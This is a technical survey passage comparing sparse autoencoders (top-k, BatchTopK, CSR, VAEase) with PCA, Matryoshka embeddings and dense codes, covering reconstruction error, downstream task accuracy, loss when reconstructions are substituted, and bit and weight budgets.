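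One of the comparison models, the frozen-decoder baseline, is a BatchTopK model with the same width and k. Its decoder directions are random and stay fixed, so training only affects how the encoder selects and scales them. The table gives the variance explained at k = 16.

| Method | AlphaEarth (d = 64) | Tessera (d = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original coordinates with the most variance | 32.5% | 12.4% |
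| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | 68.4% | 50.3% |
| PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| Frozen decoder | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| Adaptive PCA | 88% | 72% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| Matryoshka | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 91.9% |

PCA leaves 11 times as much variance unexplained as BatchTopK on AlphaEarth, and 6 times as much on Tessera. All three kinds of sparse autoencoder also beat fixed PCA, ICA, NMF and the frozen decoder at k = 8 and k = 32. Adaptive PCA is a stronger baseline, explaining 75%, 88% and 98% of the variance in AlphaEarth at k = 8, 16 and 32, and 56%, 72% and 86% in Tessera. At k = 32, which is half of AlphaEarth's dimensions, it leaves only about 2% of the variance for a learned dictionary to recover.

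A factor of 11 isn't typical, even for satellite data. Benson and colleagues repeated the comparison on three wider embeddings, with BatchTopK as the sparse model. The larger k in each pair is about a quarter of d.

| Embedding | d | Active latents | PCA | BatchTopK | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 16 | 67.6% | 87.4% | 12.4% |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 185 | 93.1% | 95.2% | 49.0% |
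| OlmoEarth | 768 | 16 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 15.3% |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 185 | 78.5% | 87.0% | 59.8% |
| MMEarth | 320 | 18 | 35.5% | 64.1% | 32.8% |
| MMEarth | 320 | 84 | 69.7% | 80.9% | 63.9% |

With about 16 active latents, PCA's unexplained variance is 1.8 to 2.6 times that of BatchTopK, which is close to the range for language models. When k is a quarter of d, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1.7. AlphaEarth's k of 16 is also a quarter of its d, but its ratio is 11, so k/d can't fully explain the differences. AlphaEarth vectors seem to suit sparse codes unusually well. The rows with few active latents for OlmoEarth and MMEarth are less certain because they come from one training run each.

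### Choosing directions and learning them

Unlike fixed PCA, a trained top-k model chooses its directions separately for each input, from a learned set that usually has more directions than the input has dimensions. Adaptive PCA also chooses separately for each input but uses PCA's directions, so it can be used to estimate how much of the gain comes from choice alone. Benson and colleagues attribute 67% of the gap between PCA and BatchTopK to choice alone on AlphaEarth at k = 16, and 50% on Tessera. The same calculation gives between 23% and 57% in the language models.

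These shares follow a pattern. The larger k is relative to d, the more of the gain comes from choice:

- 67% on AlphaEarth, where k is a quarter of d;
- 50% on Tessera and 57% on Pythia-70M, where it is an eighth;
- 45% and 47% on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, where it is a twelfth;
- 23% to 31% on the larger language models, except Qwen.

Qwen's share is 44%, but it falls to 32% if the top-k model with bypass replaces the ordinary one.

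A plausible reason is that PCA provides only d directions. Keeping the largest quarter of an input's components preserves most of its length. But when k is 64 and d is 4,096, the content of a typical token is probably spread over far more than 64 components, so even the best 64 miss most of it. On Pythia-6.9B, choosing components separately for each token only lowers the content FVU from 0.745 to 0.639. Learned directions help more because a single one can represent a combination of many components that often occur together. However, the pattern is based on eleven data points, and k is 64 for all the language models, so a smaller k/d also means a larger model. Something else about large models could be responsible.

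The split also depends on which directions the model can choose from. The frozen-decoder baseline chooses from 1,024 random directions, and replacing adaptive PCA with it lowers the share due to choice to 28% on AlphaEarth and 4% on Tessera. On the three wider embeddings, the frozen decoder does worse than fixed PCA, so the share due to choice is negative. On Copernicus-FM, it explains 12% of the variance, compared with 68% for PCA. AlphaEarth's 64 principal components are evidently a much better set to choose from than 1,024 random directions. The effect of "choice alone" therefore always depends on the set of directions available, and adaptive PCA chooses from directions that already fit the data.

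The number of directions seems to matter less than their quality. On AlphaEarth and Tessera, going from 512 to 2,048 latents at k = 16 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. The half-width GPT-2 autoencoder has 2d latents, about as many as adaptive PCA would need if it used one latent for each sign of each component. Its content FVU was 0.176, compared with 0.362 for adaptive PCA, so learning better directions roughly halved the error without adding any. Going from 2d to 8d latents reduced it by another quarter, to 0.131. The two scores come from slightly different samples of tokens, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

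With 64 active latents on a large language model, most of the advantage over PCA seems to come from the learned dictionary. When k is a sizeable fraction of a compact embedding's dimensions, an adaptive version of PCA achieves at least half of the advantage without a trained dictionary.

### One active latent

At k = 1, the natural comparison is with k-means clustering, which also represents each input with a single active latent, its cluster. In informal experiments on two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance. The better sparse autoencoders for the same layers explain more than 90%, but activate many more latents per token. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, and a top-k model with k = 32 explained about 95%.

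Massive activations may account for much of these high scores from a single latent. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds 82% of the variance in the layer of Pythia-70M they studied. If the vectors in the clustering experiments had a similarly dominant component, PCA with k = 1 would score about as well as k-means. A few clusters could also capture most of the total variance by separating tokens with massive activations from the rest. Measuring error outside the first component would test clustering better.

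Even with that reservation, the clustering scores make it harder to infer sparse features from high explained variance. K-means assumes that each input belongs to a group, rather than being a sum of features. If k-means comes within ten points of a sparse autoencoder on explained variance, a high score gives little reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

### Is there a test against a trained dense autoencoder?

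All the comparisons so far use PCA or a relative of it instead of a trained dense autoencoder. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, also plots a PCA baseline, but that baseline keeps every component. It reconstructs perfectly with about d active latents, so it doesn't show how PCA performs at equal k.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It uses vectors with 256 coordinates from a network that generates molecules. A BatchTopK model with 1,024 latents, 64 of them active on average, had a normalized squared error of 0.00151. The error of a narrow linear autoencoder with 128 latents was 0.00263, about 1.7 times as much. But the narrow model had an L1 penalty that left only about 68 of its latents active on average, so it was a small sparse autoencoder rather than a dense one. The penalty may also have raised its error by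 shrinking the latents' values.

No experiment appears to have compared a dense autoencoder with exactly k latents to a top-k model with k active ones. This hardly matters for linear decoders, because PCA already gives the best reconstruction among them. A dense autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder could fit a curved surface to the data, but nobody seems to have tested whether that would let it match a top-k model on GPT-2, where PCA is behind by a factor of 3.9, or on Copernicus-FM, where PCA is behind by a factor of only 1.4 at k ≈ 185.

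## Is the extra information useful for tasks and for the model being studied?

Squared error counts all variance equally, whether or not anything depends on it. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and a classifier reads only the second. A code that keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with its mean has an FVU of about 0.01, but it loses all the information the classifier uses. Keeping only the second coordinate would preserve that information, even though the FVU would be about 0.99. So the low error of a top-k model doesn't guarantee a useful code. Researchers check usefulness either by using the code for a task, such as classifying images, or by putting the reconstruction back into the network and measuring how the network's predictions change.

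### Sparse codes and short dense embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a network computes to represent an input, so that similar inputs get similar vectors. Search systems store millions of them, and shorter ones take less space to store and less computation to compare. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, compared a dense and a sparse way to shrink embeddings.

The dense method, Matryoshka representation learning, trains a network so that the first few coordinates of its embedding can be used on their own. One classifier uses the first 8 coordinates, another uses the first 16, and so on up to the full length, and the training objective is the sum of their losses. A user can then cut every embedding to its first 8 or 16 coordinates. The result is a dense code, but the network isn't an autoencoder, since no decoder reconstructs the input. Matryoshka is a stronger baseline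 than PCA because it is trained entirely for the task.

The sparse method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), leaves the network as it is and trains a top-k autoencoder on its embeddings. Besides the squared error, the training objective has a contrastive term, which for input i in a batch is

−log [ exp(z_i·z_i) / (exp(z_i·z_i) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j)) ]

where z_i is the sparse code of input i. The term is small when a code overlaps little with the codes of other inputs. For example, take two codes that each have two active latents with value 1. The term is 0.69 if they share both latents, 0.31 if they share one and 0.13 if they share none. Training therefore pushes different inputs toward different latents, which should make them easier to tell apart.

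Wen and colleagues match the two methods by "active dimension", the length of the dense vector or the k of the sparse one. The reconstruction experiments match them by the same quantity.

### Results on images

The cleanest test compares Matryoshka and CSR on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Both methods use the same image network, ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates. Matryoshka trains the whole network, whereas CSR trains only the autoencoder, whose sparse codes have a width of 8,192. Each test image receives the category of the training image with the nearest code, and the table gives the resulting accuracy. SVD is a linear compression that approximates the network's classification layer with fewer dimensions. The full embedding scores 71.2%.

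| Active dimensions | SVD | Matryoshka | Top-k without contrastive term | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.1% | 62.2% | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| 16 | 46.0% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 60.8% | 69.5% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| 64 | 67.0% | 70.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| 256 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% | 71.3% |

With 8 active dimensions, the plain top-k code scores five points higher than Matryoshka. From 32 to 256, it scores slightly lower, and only the version with the contrastive term stays ahead of Matryoshka. SVD performs very poorly at 8 dimensions but beats the plain top-k code at 256. So on this task, sparsity alone gives a large advantage only when very few dimensions are active.

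Results with a trained linear classifier are similar. With 8 active dimensions, it reaches 73.5% on the plain top-k code and 66.6% on the Matryoshka code. The two methods are equal at 64, and Matryoshka leads from 128 upward. Part of the gap at 8 may come from the classifier, which has about a thousand times as many weights on the top-k code because its input is 8,192 latents instead of 8 coordinates. This can't explain the whole gap, because the nearest-neighbor test has no classifier to train and still shows a five-point difference.

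The pattern changes when the task is to match images with captions. Wen and colleagues used a version of CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space, which here has 512 coordinates. They fine-tuned it on each dataset, with or without the Matryoshka objective. The scores below are for image-to-text search on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measure how well the top five results cover the correct matches.

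| Active dimensions | Matryoshka | Top-k without contrastive term | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| 128 | 64.2% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| 64 | 62.6% | 56.3% | 62.8% |

Here the plain top-k code beats Matryoshka in seven of eight comparisons with a budget of 256 and loses seven of eight at 64, the opposite of the pattern on ImageNet. The comparisons cover two datasets, both search directions, and models trained either on the dataset itself or on other data. CSR wins all of them, though at 64 its lead on the MS COCO test is only 0.1 points. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline at small k to dead latents.

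### Results on text

The text results in *Beyond Matryoshka* are harder to interpret because they compare different base models. On a set of online banking questions, CSR with 32 active latents classified 91.0% correctly, while a Matryoshka model called Nomic scored 80.6% with 64 coordinates. Much of this gap could come from the base models. CSR started from the embeddings of NV-Embed-V2, a much larger model that scores 92.2% at full length, while Nomic scores only 83.7% even with 256 coordinates.

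*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed this problem by applying both methods to the same base model. The table shows average scores for two text-embedding models across six kinds of task, including classification, clustering and search.

| Active dimensions | e5-Mistral-7B: Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2 | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2 |
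|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| 16 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 44.3 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

The sparse codes score higher in every row, by ten points or more when the budget is 4 or less. At a budget of 64, CSR leads by 4.8 points on e5-Mistral, which Guo and colleagues had to adapt to Matryoshka themselves, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3, whose developers included Matryoshka in its original training. Better Matryoshka training evidently closes most of the gap at that budget.

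CSR's lead also varies by task, which the averages don't show. On e5-Mistral with 16 active dimensions, CSR leads Matryoshka by 21 points in classification but by only half a point in search. With 4 or 2 active dimensions, it is slightly behind in search.

CSRv2 changes the training in three ways. It starts with k = 64 and lowers k gradually, so that fewer latents die. It uses labels in the contrastive term, so that inputs of the same category get similar codes. It also fine-tunes the whole base model. Matryoshka also uses labels and trains the whole model, so these changes make the comparison between the two methods fairer. On e5-Mistral, CSRv2 scores 58.4 with two active latents, while Matryoshka scores 56.4 with 32 coordinates.

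Guo and colleagues also added the changes to CSR one at a time, with two active latents. Gradually lowering k raised the average score by 1.2 points, using labels raised it by 4.9, and the two together raised it by 9.1. Fine-tuning the base model added another 5.1. None of these changes makes the code larger. A sparse code can therefore score much higher than a dense one on tasks, but how much higher depends heavily on training it for the task as well as for reconstruction.

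### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

For interpretability, a code should retain the information that the studied model uses. To test this, researchers usually run a language model on some text, replace the vectors at one layer with their reconstructions, and run the remaining layers on the result. They then measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token.

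Papers often report the rise as a share of the worst case. *VASAE* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders whose directions line up with words, uses a typical version:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the model's normal loss, L_rec is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the vectors. A score of 1 means the reconstructions don't raise the loss, and 0 means they are no better than zeros. The score can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because replacing a whole layer with zeros can raise the loss enormously. If the three losses are 3, 3.5 and 13, the score is 0.95, even though the rise of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability has fallen by about 39%.

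The loss can also stay the same when the predictions change. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss doesn't change. Many researchers therefore also use the KL divergence, which compares the full sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.42 in this example.

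### Why a small squared error can do a lot of damage

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that a top-k autoencoder with k = 8 explained 96% of the variance in a middle layer of the language model Pythia-410M, but substituting its reconstructions raised the loss by about 76%. In the smaller Pythia-70M, an autoencoder with the same k explained only 81% of the variance, but the loss rose by a similar 66%.

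Part of the explanation is that the larger model's vectors have 18 times as much variance as the smaller model's. Almost all of that variance is in one direction, much like the dominant components that Delisle and Tan measured. The squared error was 3.7 times as large as in the smaller model, but dividing it by so much variance made it look small.

The other part is that the later layers don't respond equally to all directions. If the reconstruction differs from the original vector by δ, the change in loss is approximately

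L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g·δ

where g is the gradient of the loss, which gives the sensitivity to each coordinate. Suppose g = (0, 2). An error of (3, 0) leaves the loss unchanged, while an error of (0, 0.5) raises it by 1, even though its squared length is 36 times smaller. Training on squared error takes no account of g, so with few active latents it favors directions with high variance over directions that matter for the prediction.

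The 76% figure is not typical of a well-trained autoencoder, because the autoencoders in the main experiment were trained on only 10 million tokens. With 50 million, the rise in loss for Pythia-70M at k = 8 was 33% instead of 66%, while the explained variance increased only from 81% to 86%. At k = 32, training on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the rise in loss from 27% to 10% in the smaller model and from 29% to 8% in the larger one. The loss improved much more than one would expect from the explained variance, which is another reason to measure the loss directly.

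### Are sparse reconstructions worse than random errors?

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 seemed to show that sparse autoencoders make especially harmful errors. It replaced residual stream vectors either with their sparse reconstructions or with vectors the same distance away in random directions. The sparse reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacements did, measured by KL divergence. The gap persisted when only one token's vector was replaced, and shrinkage didn't explain it. Two errors of the same size should have had similar effects if squared error were a good guide to damage.

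The choice of random errors mattered. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and that choosing a direction uniformly at random ignores this. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. They also tried differences between pairs of real vectors.

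Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original gap with uniformly random errors, but more realistic random errors generally did about as much damage as the sparse reconstructions. At layer 6, the effects were nearly the same for autoencoders with various numbers of active latents. Other layers differed considerably, so the new baseline doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, the 2024 result seems to come mostly from comparing sparse errors with unusually harmless ones. This is only partly reassuring, because an autoencoder that preferentially kept the information GPT-2 uses should do less damage than a realistic random error, and these autoencoders generally didn't.

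*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It gradually moved GPT-2's vectors toward various targets and recorded where the model's response changed sharply. Sparse reconstructions behaved mostly like real vectors, with a small but systematic shift.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether some parts of the error hurt the model's performance more than others. They split the error into a part that a linear function of the original vector can predict and a remainder, added each part back to the reconstruction separately, and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so within one layer the size of the error seems to be a reasonable guide to how much it hurts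 performance.

That suggests a top-k model's lower squared error should usually help it against a dense code too, but these experiments don't test it. They compare sparse reconstructions with the original vectors or with noise, not with PCA at the same k. PCA's errors might also do less harm for their size, because they lie in the directions with the least variance, and Lee and Heimersheim found that errors matched to the data's covariance did more damage than uniformly random ones.

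### Training for predictions instead of squared error

If squared error is the wrong target, an autoencoder can be trained on the model's predictions instead. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a top-k version of this method, which runs the language model once normally and once with the reconstructions, then trains the autoencoder to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Lee and Heimersheim note that autoencoders trained this way generally have high squared error but low KL divergence. A code can therefore preserve the predictions while reconstructing the vector poorly.

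This kind of training takes a lot of compute because each step passes gradients back through the language model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that methods using such gradients still raise loss significantly. Chen and colleagues instead keep the autoencoder fixed and fine-tune the language model to work with its reconstructions, but the adapted model is then no longer quite the one the researcher set out to study.

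Substituting an autoencoder's reconstructions usually raises the model's loss, but in October 2026 *ScopeSAE* reported a loss about 0.2 lower than that of the unmodified model. Its autoencoder uses the actual next token to select which layer to reconstruct, which could reveal the answer. However, the loss still fell by 0.21 when the selection used only the model's own top prediction. A lower loss is useful for prediction, but it also means that the predictions have changed, so it does not show that the code reproduces the original model more faithfully.

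### A comparison with 16 PCA components

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-k code with PCA at the same k. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, but slightly lowers its average accuracy on four shifted versions of the test, such as sketches and unusual renderings, from 59.5% to 59.1%. The paper uses the codes to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model's image vectors.

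A top-16 autoencoder with 2,048 latents was trained on the original model's vectors and then frozen. During fine-tuning, one penalty discourages any change in a vector that isn't explained by changes in its latents. A second penalty discourages previously inactive latents from becoming active on an image. The model can still freely strengthen or weaken the latents that were already active. The PCA version uses 16 principal components and has a similar first penalty, but its second penalty discourages any change in the components' values.

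| Limit on changes | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Squared size of the change | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| 16 PCA components | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| Top-16 autoencoder | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The sparse code beats PCA by 0.1 points on the shifted tests, which is no larger than its standard deviation over three training runs. Penalizing the squared size of the change, without any code, does as well as PCA. Nearly all of the benefit evidently comes from keeping the vectors close to the originals, and Morelli and colleagues call the extra gain marginal. The second penalties also differ, so even a larger gap wouldn't have isolated the effect of the code.

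The choice of k had a much larger effect than the choice between PCA and a sparse code. The average on the shifted tests fell to about 62% with 8 active latents instead of 16, and to about 61% with 32, although Morelli and colleagues didn't readjust the strength of the penalties. The sparse version did better on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP does badly. It scored 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6) on the shifted test, compared with 34.7 for the penalty on squared size. Morelli and colleagues report no PCA result for that dataset.

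## Does the advantage survive other ways of counting the budget?

At equal k, a top-k code requires more storage than a PCA code because it must also record which latents are active, and it needs a far larger dictionary. This is the strongest objection to the results so far, because PCA might catch up if it could use an equal budget for extra components. How much it catches up depends on whether the budget is measured in bits, weights or the power of the decoder. The calculations below use d = 768, n = 3,072 and k = 64 unless another model is named.

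### Counting bits

Suppose each coefficient takes 8 bits. PCA's code then takes 64 × 8 = 512 bits. The top-k code takes the same 512 bits for its values and up to 444 more to record which latents are active, for a total of up to 956. With 956 bits, PCA could keep about 120 components instead of 64. The number of extra components depends on the precision, since 444 bits can store 111 coefficients at 4 bits each but only 28 at 16 bits.

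Nobody appears to have compared a top-64 model with PCA at 120 components, but the errors that Delisle and Tan measured put an upper bound on how much variance the extra components could explain. PCA orders its components by variance, so no later component can explain more than the average of the 64 they used. On GPT-2, those 64 explain 45.5% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Another 56 could add at most 56/64 of that, leaving at least 14.7% unexplained, compared with 14.1% for the top-k model. The real gap must be wider, because later components explain less than earlier ones.

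The same calculation favors the top-k model on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though their wider dictionaries raise the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active to as many as 600. For the other five language models, the limit is too loose to show which autoencoder is better.

On GPT-2, the two methods can also be compared at almost the same number of bits. A top-k code with 32 active latents takes about 509 bits, 256 for the values and about 253 to record which latents are active, while PCA with 64 components takes 512. The top-k model left 18.3% of the content variance unexplained and PCA left 54.5%, so PCA's error is 3.0 times as large at nearly equal bits, compared with 3.9 times at equal k.

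But 8 bits per coefficient is a wasteful way to store a dense code. With about 960 bits, a dense code for GPT-2 could give 4 bits to each of the 64 leading components and 1 bit to each of the other 703. If the coefficients were Gaussian, the best 4-bit rounding would lose about 1% of a component's variance and the best 1-bit rounding about 36%. The content FVU would be roughly

0.455 × 0.01 + 0.545 × 0.36 ≈ 0.20

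That isn't far above the top-k model's 0.14. Coefficients with heavier tails would have larger rounding errors, but dividing the bits better would reduce them. The top-k code could also store its values with fewer bits. So the advantage over a well-designed dense code might be small, but it hasn't been measured. The dense code would still have 767 active latents, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to inspect only 64.

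In practice, recording which latents are active often takes more than the theoretical 7 bits per latent. *Lexico* (2024) compresses the key-value cache, the vectors that a language model keeps for text it has already processed, and stores a 16-bit index with each 8-bit value. In that format, 64 active latents take as much space as 192 dense 8-bit coefficients.

A commercial test suggests that sparse codes can be worth the extra space their indices take up. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) compared two compressed embeddings for recommending items. The sparse code had 32 of 4,096 latents active, each stored as a 32-bit value and a 32-bit index, and the dense Matryoshka embedding had 64 coordinates of 32 bits. Both take 25.6 GB per 100 million items. In a live test with about 8.5 million users per version, the sparse code raised the click-through rate by 3.44%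 over an older model, the dense embedding raised it by 1.89%, and the full 768-coordinate embedding raised it by 4.86%. The storage format favored the dense embedding, because the sparse code used 32 bits for each index when 12 are enough to identify one of 4,096 latents. The live test measured usefulness for recommendation, not reconstruction error.

### What description-length studies found

Description length is the number of bits needed to send someone a set of vectors to within a given error, including the decoder that rebuilds them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this measure to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the decoder once and a code for every input. With B bits per value, each code takes at most about

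k × (B + log₂ n) bits

This overstates the cost slightly, since it also pays for the order of the active latents.

For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, because the sparse code explains only 93% of the variance, while the full vector loses only rounding error. A better comparison would be PCA with about 200 components, which would also take about 1,405 bits, but they don't test it.

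They also consider an extreme sparse code with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They put its length at 13,993 bits, but the formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Even at the lower figure, the extreme code is longer than the ordinary one, so their conclusion holds.

Their experiment on handwritten digits is more informative because it compares models with the same error on test images. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different widths and numbers of active latents to that error, then computed the length of the codes. The densest codes were long because they contained many values, and some of the latents in those models began to resemble PCA components. The sparsest codes were long because each active latent had to be identified within a very wide dictionary. The shortest codes were in between. This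 supports sparse codes over dense ones at equal error, but not the smallest possible k. All the models were sparse autoencoders, so PCA itself could have done better or worse than the densest of them.

Later work tries to use fewer bits to record which latents are active (the support). *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies vectors from the image model DINOv3 and finds that the support is the largest part of the description. It groups latents into blocks that switch on together. With 3,072 latents in blocks of four, choosing 16 blocks takes about 109 bits, compared with 444 for choosing 64 latents separately. At the same error, blocks gave shorter codes than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest.

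At equal k, grouping latents can reduce accuracy. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained GPT-2 autoencoders with 24,576 latents and 120 active. Specifying which latents are active takes about 1,089 bits for an ordinary top-k model and about 179 bits for a model that activates 20 groups of six. Substituting the reconstructions into the language model recovered 99.6% of its loss with top-k and 98.7% with groups, so grouping roughly tripled the unrecovered loss.

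### Counting weights

The top-k autoencoder has about 4.7 million weights, 96 times as many as PCA with 64 components. PCA has only 49,152 because it uses the same matrix as encoder and decoder. But all inputs share these weights, so the number of weights per input falls as the number of inputs grows.

Rebuilding vectors from stored codes requires only the decoder. At 8 bits per weight, the sparse decoder takes about 18.5 million bits more than PCA's. That adds less than 4 bits per token, or half a dense coefficient, when spread over the five million tokens in Delisle and Tan's training sets. With only 10,000 vectors, it adds 1,848 bits per vector, nearly twice the length of the sparse code. The decoder's size therefore matters when compressing a small archive but is negligible when studying a language model on billions of tokens.

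Even when many inputs share the dictionary, a device needs memory to hold it. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports that 16 active directions per token make the key-value cache of Llama-3.1-8B four times smaller, but this figure leaves out the dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) accounts for dictionary storage during training. Its objective includes the usual penalties for reconstruction error and active latents, plus a penalty for each dictionary direction that at least one input uses. Using another direction therefore improves the objective only if it reduces the other penalties by more than it adds.

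The number of weights also matters when training data are scarce, since a model with 96 times as many weights can more easily memorize its examples. Testing on new inputs can detect this, and Delisle and Tan's top-k models passed that test. Giving a dense autoencoder with 64 latents as many weights as the top-k model wouldn't help it beat PCA unless its decoder were nonlinear.

### Local PCA on GPT-2

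Dalili and Mahdavi also ran an experiment in which the support takes up little of the budget. They collected residual stream vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 on ordinary web text, sorted 120,000 of them into 256 clusters with k-means, and fitted a separate 16-component PCA to each cluster. On 30,000 other vectors, the local PCAs explained 84.0% of the variance, while a single global PCA with 256 components explained 74.5%.

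Each test vector could draw on up to 16 of the 256 clusters, with 16 coefficients per cluster, so its reconstruction could use 256 coefficients, the same number as the global PCA. The experiment therefore compares the methods at equal k, with 256 active directions out of 4,096, rather than 16 coefficients against 256.

Because the directions come in groups of 16, choosing 16 clusters from 256 takes at most 83 bits, while choosing 256 directions individually from 4,096 would take about 1,376. At 8 bits per coefficient, global PCA could use those 83 bits to store 10 or 11 more components. Its first 256 components explain an average of 0.29 percentage points each, so 11 more would add about 3 points at most, bringing it to 78%, still well below local PCA's 84.0%. Local PCA also has 16 times as many direction weights, but its gain was measured on vectors it wasn't fitted to, so memorizing them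 can't explain it.

Dalili and Mahdavi describe the vectors as raw, which is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that one direction holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. If that were true of this sample, the first component of global PCA would have explained at least 97% of the variance. Perhaps the sample left out the tokens with massive activations, or the vectors had already been rescaled. In either case, the scores would be closer to content variance and therefore more informative. The experiment still covers only one layer and a large k, a third of d, and local PCA is related to the top-k autoencoder but is not an example of one.

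### Giving the dense model a nonlinear decoder

An autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder is not subject to the PCA bound, because a single latent can encode both which feature is active and how strongly. In the three-armed star, PCA with one component leaves half the variance unexplained. If the strengths lie between 0 and 1, a dense encoder could represent a strength of 0.4 as 0.4 on the first arm, 1.4 on the second and 2.4 on the third. A nonlinear decoder could then read the arm from the whole number and the strength from the decimals, and reconstruct every input exactly.

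In principle, one latent can encode any number of coordinates. For example, the decimals of 0.12 and 0.34 can alternate in a single number, 0.1324, and a sufficiently powerful decoder can separate them again. Packing 768 8-bit coordinates into one latent would require 6,144 bits of precision, so the budget would have to be counted in bits rather than latents to reveal the packing. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* cites a related theorem that variational autoencoders with a powerful enough decoder can reconstruct a finite training set perfectly with one active latent, whatever the structure of the data. This is memorization, and it isn't guaranteed to work on new inputs.

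A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to its latents during training, and a penalty pushes latents that don't help reconstruction towards pure noise. If the decoder is linear, a latent that is noise for some inputs would corrupt their reconstructions unless its decoder direction shrank to zero, which would make the latent useless for every input. A linear VAE therefore tends to keep a fixed set of active latents, like a dense autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* proposes a variant called VAEase, which multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level. This suppresses the noisy latents, so the active set can change from input to input.

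Experiments on artificial data show the effect of the decoder. When the decoders were linear and the data came from three four-dimensional flat spaces, the VAE used 13 latents for every input, about the 12 that a fixed set needs to cover all three spaces. A top-k model with k = 4 also had negligible error. When the decoders were nonlinear and the data came from four curved surfaces with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, 30 in all, the VAE used 17 to 21 active latents, so it seems to have reused some latents for several surfaces. That was still more than the top-k model's 10.

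The table gives the results on real data, with the average number of active latents in brackets. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Decoder | VAE | Top-k | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Deep | 9.81 (18.0) | 10.1 (16.0) | 9.71 (16.2) |
| Pictures of clothing | Deep | 8.42 (18.1) | 8.11 (15.0) | 8.39 (12.4) |
| Vectors from a Pythia language model | Linear | 48.0 (87.9) | 45.1 (30.0) | 39.5 (22.5) |
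| Embeddings of Yelp reviews | Linear | 0.277 (90.0) | 0.217 (30.0) | 0.187 (16.7) |

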